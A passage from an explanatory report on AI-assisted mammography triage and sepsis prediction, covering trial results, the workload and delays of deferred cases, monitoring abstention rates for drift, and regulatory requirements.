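Two other studies reduced radiologists' reading of mammograms from women the AI scored as low risk. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the randomised Swedish MASAI trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. In a Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of all mammograms in that study.

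| Study | Who read low-risk mammograms | Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Change in radiologists' workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 5.7 | 6.7 | Not measured directly |
| MASAI | One radiologist | 5.0 | 6.4 | −44% |
| Spanish study | Nobody | 6.3 | 7.3 | −63.6% |

The MASAI figures in the table come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the Spanish ones from the study's abstract on Cancer.fr.

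*Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result, are a better test of whether it is safe to skip a reading than the detection rate. A higher detection rate doesn't show that skipping is safe, because it leaves out the cancers that screening missed. According to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), MASAI randomised 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That is roughly 82 women compared with 93. The difference is too small to show an improvement, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse. This is the strongest evidence so far that a screening programme can safely give clear cases less attention, although one radiologist still looked at each of them.

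In the Spanish study, the recall rate rose by 14.8%, which did not meet the study's noninferiority criterion. Detection also rose, and both increases came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices, both rates stayed the same and the workload fell by 65.5%.

An even larger UK trial, now under way, will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second mammogram reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

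### What happens to the deferred cases

The cases left for people take longer than average. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on mammograms labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, removing the 59% labelled normal would save about 46% of the reading time. The true saving might be larger, because the label probably led radiologists to read these mammograms faster.

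Disagreements between the AI and a radiologist create extra work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) simulated the use of Google's mammography AI as the second reader in five British screening services. Ordinary human readings fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but readings to settle disagreements rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The paper's totals imply that each reading to settle a disagreement counts as five ordinary readings, so the increase offset a fifth of the reduction in ordinary readings.

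This extra work also tends to fall on the most experienced staff. Some British services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not settle disagreements. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers had to review every mammogram that only the AI flagged for recall. A programme short of senior radiologists could therefore have a longer queue even if it saved thousands of readings.

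Radiologists who read only the cases the AI leaves them would also see a different mix of patients. In PRAIM's AI group, the rate of detected cancer was 6.4 per 1,000 women overall and 15.7 per 1,000 among those not labelled normal. Radiologists might become more alert if cancers were more common, or they might tire sooner without easy cases. PRAIM's data can't show which would happen, because its radiologists read the normal cases too. Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation that radiologists' performance would stay the same.

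Deferral can also delay an answer. In a live test of Google's system, the AI finished its reading a median of 17.7 minutes after the screening, while the first human reading came after 2.08 days. A programme that released clear results immediately would leave the deferred women waiting for days, and they might guess that the AI had deferred their cases. A delay of a few days rarely matters in breast screening, but even a few hours can matter in sepsis. COMPOSER limits the delay by trying again every hour, when new measurements may have arrived.

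The most dangerous outcome is that staff mistake an abstention for reassurance. COMPOSER produces no alert for either an indeterminate hour or a low-risk hour, so a nurse who sees no alert can't tell which it was. In one intensive care group from the 2021 validation, 1.2% of the hours with a low score were septic. The reported abstention rates imply that about 2% of the indeterminate hours were septic.

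Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat indeterminate cases differently from low-risk ones. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much information is missing, so that a patient with few blood results would prompt a request for more tests. This seems much better than showing staff nothing, but a message alone may not be enough. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians told that the model was deferring to them still missed more diagnoses than they did without AI.

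### Abstention rates as a warning of drift

Models often become less reliable as patients, equipment or treatments change, a problem called *drift*. Detecting drift from errors takes time because the hospital has to wait for confirmed diagnoses, but the abstention rate is available immediately. Shashikumar and colleagues propose checking this rate every week or month, and reviewing or retraining the model when the rate changes.

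Each hospital needs its own baseline for the share of chest X-rays that AI handles without a radiologist. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that this share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies, largely because they included different patients.

The hospital also has to allow for chance. Suppose a model normally abstains for 15% of patients and the hospital sees 400 a week. The weekly rate then has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would sound above 20.4%. A lasting rise to 18% would usually go unnoticed. If the hospital pooled four weeks, the limit would be 17.7%, and it would probably detect the rise, but only after a month. (These figures count each patient once. Hourly predictions for the same patient resemble each other, so treating them as separate cases would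 cause false alarms.)

Scores can also drift without changing the abstention rate. PRAIM's thresholds were meant to label about 60% of mammograms as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and to abstain on the remaining 38.5%. If a new scanner raised all the scores, the shares might become 55%, 6.5% and 38.5%. The AI would abstain just as often but give more than four times as many warnings. The programme therefore needs to track the shares of normal and highly suspicious labels as well as the abstention rate.

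Kelly and colleagues saw this kind of shift when they ran Google's system in London without letting it affect patients' care. They had set its thresholds using mammograms from 2016. In 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they reset the thresholds, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked mammograms by risk as well as before, so only the thresholds were off. Rates varied so much from week to week that smaller changes would have been hard to spot.

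Even tracking every type of answer can't detect when a model is confidently wrong about familiar-looking patients, so monitoring also requires confirmed outcomes. For instance, if doctors begin treating infections earlier, the same blood results may indicate a different risk of sepsis without looking unusual. The UC San Diego team tracked the typical values of COMPOSER's inputs and checked its sensitivity and the share of correct alerts every two weeks. They had not needed to retrain it by the time they published.

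### What guidelines and regulators ask

Kladny and colleagues report that FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, requires models to provide calibrated uncertainty outputs as part of *traceability*, the ability to check how a system behaves. In more general terms, they describe the standards that American and European device regulators rely on as stressing continuous monitoring, transparency and outputs that users can interpret. A prediction set or an abstention could help a manufacturer meet these expectations, but the manufacturer would have to show that the method works in the clinic where doctors use it and that the doctors understand what its outputs mean.

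Thresholds that met a target for one model may not meet it after an update, because the new model gives different scores. During PRAIM, Vara changed its AI models three times and its software ten times. The hospital at UC San Diego had a *predetermined change control plan*, which set the levels of performance at which it would retrain COMPOSER. Such a plan could also require new calibration cases and another check of the abstention rate after every update.

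Rules outside device regulation can also prevent a hospital from acting on an AI's confident answers. Kelly and colleagues point out that the British screening programme requires two human readers for every mammogram. At the time of their study, the programme's computer system couldn't record AI results automatically and required a reason for each recall, which the AI didn't provide. Even if the rules changed, the programme would have to keep a second human reader available for mammograms that the AI cannot process.
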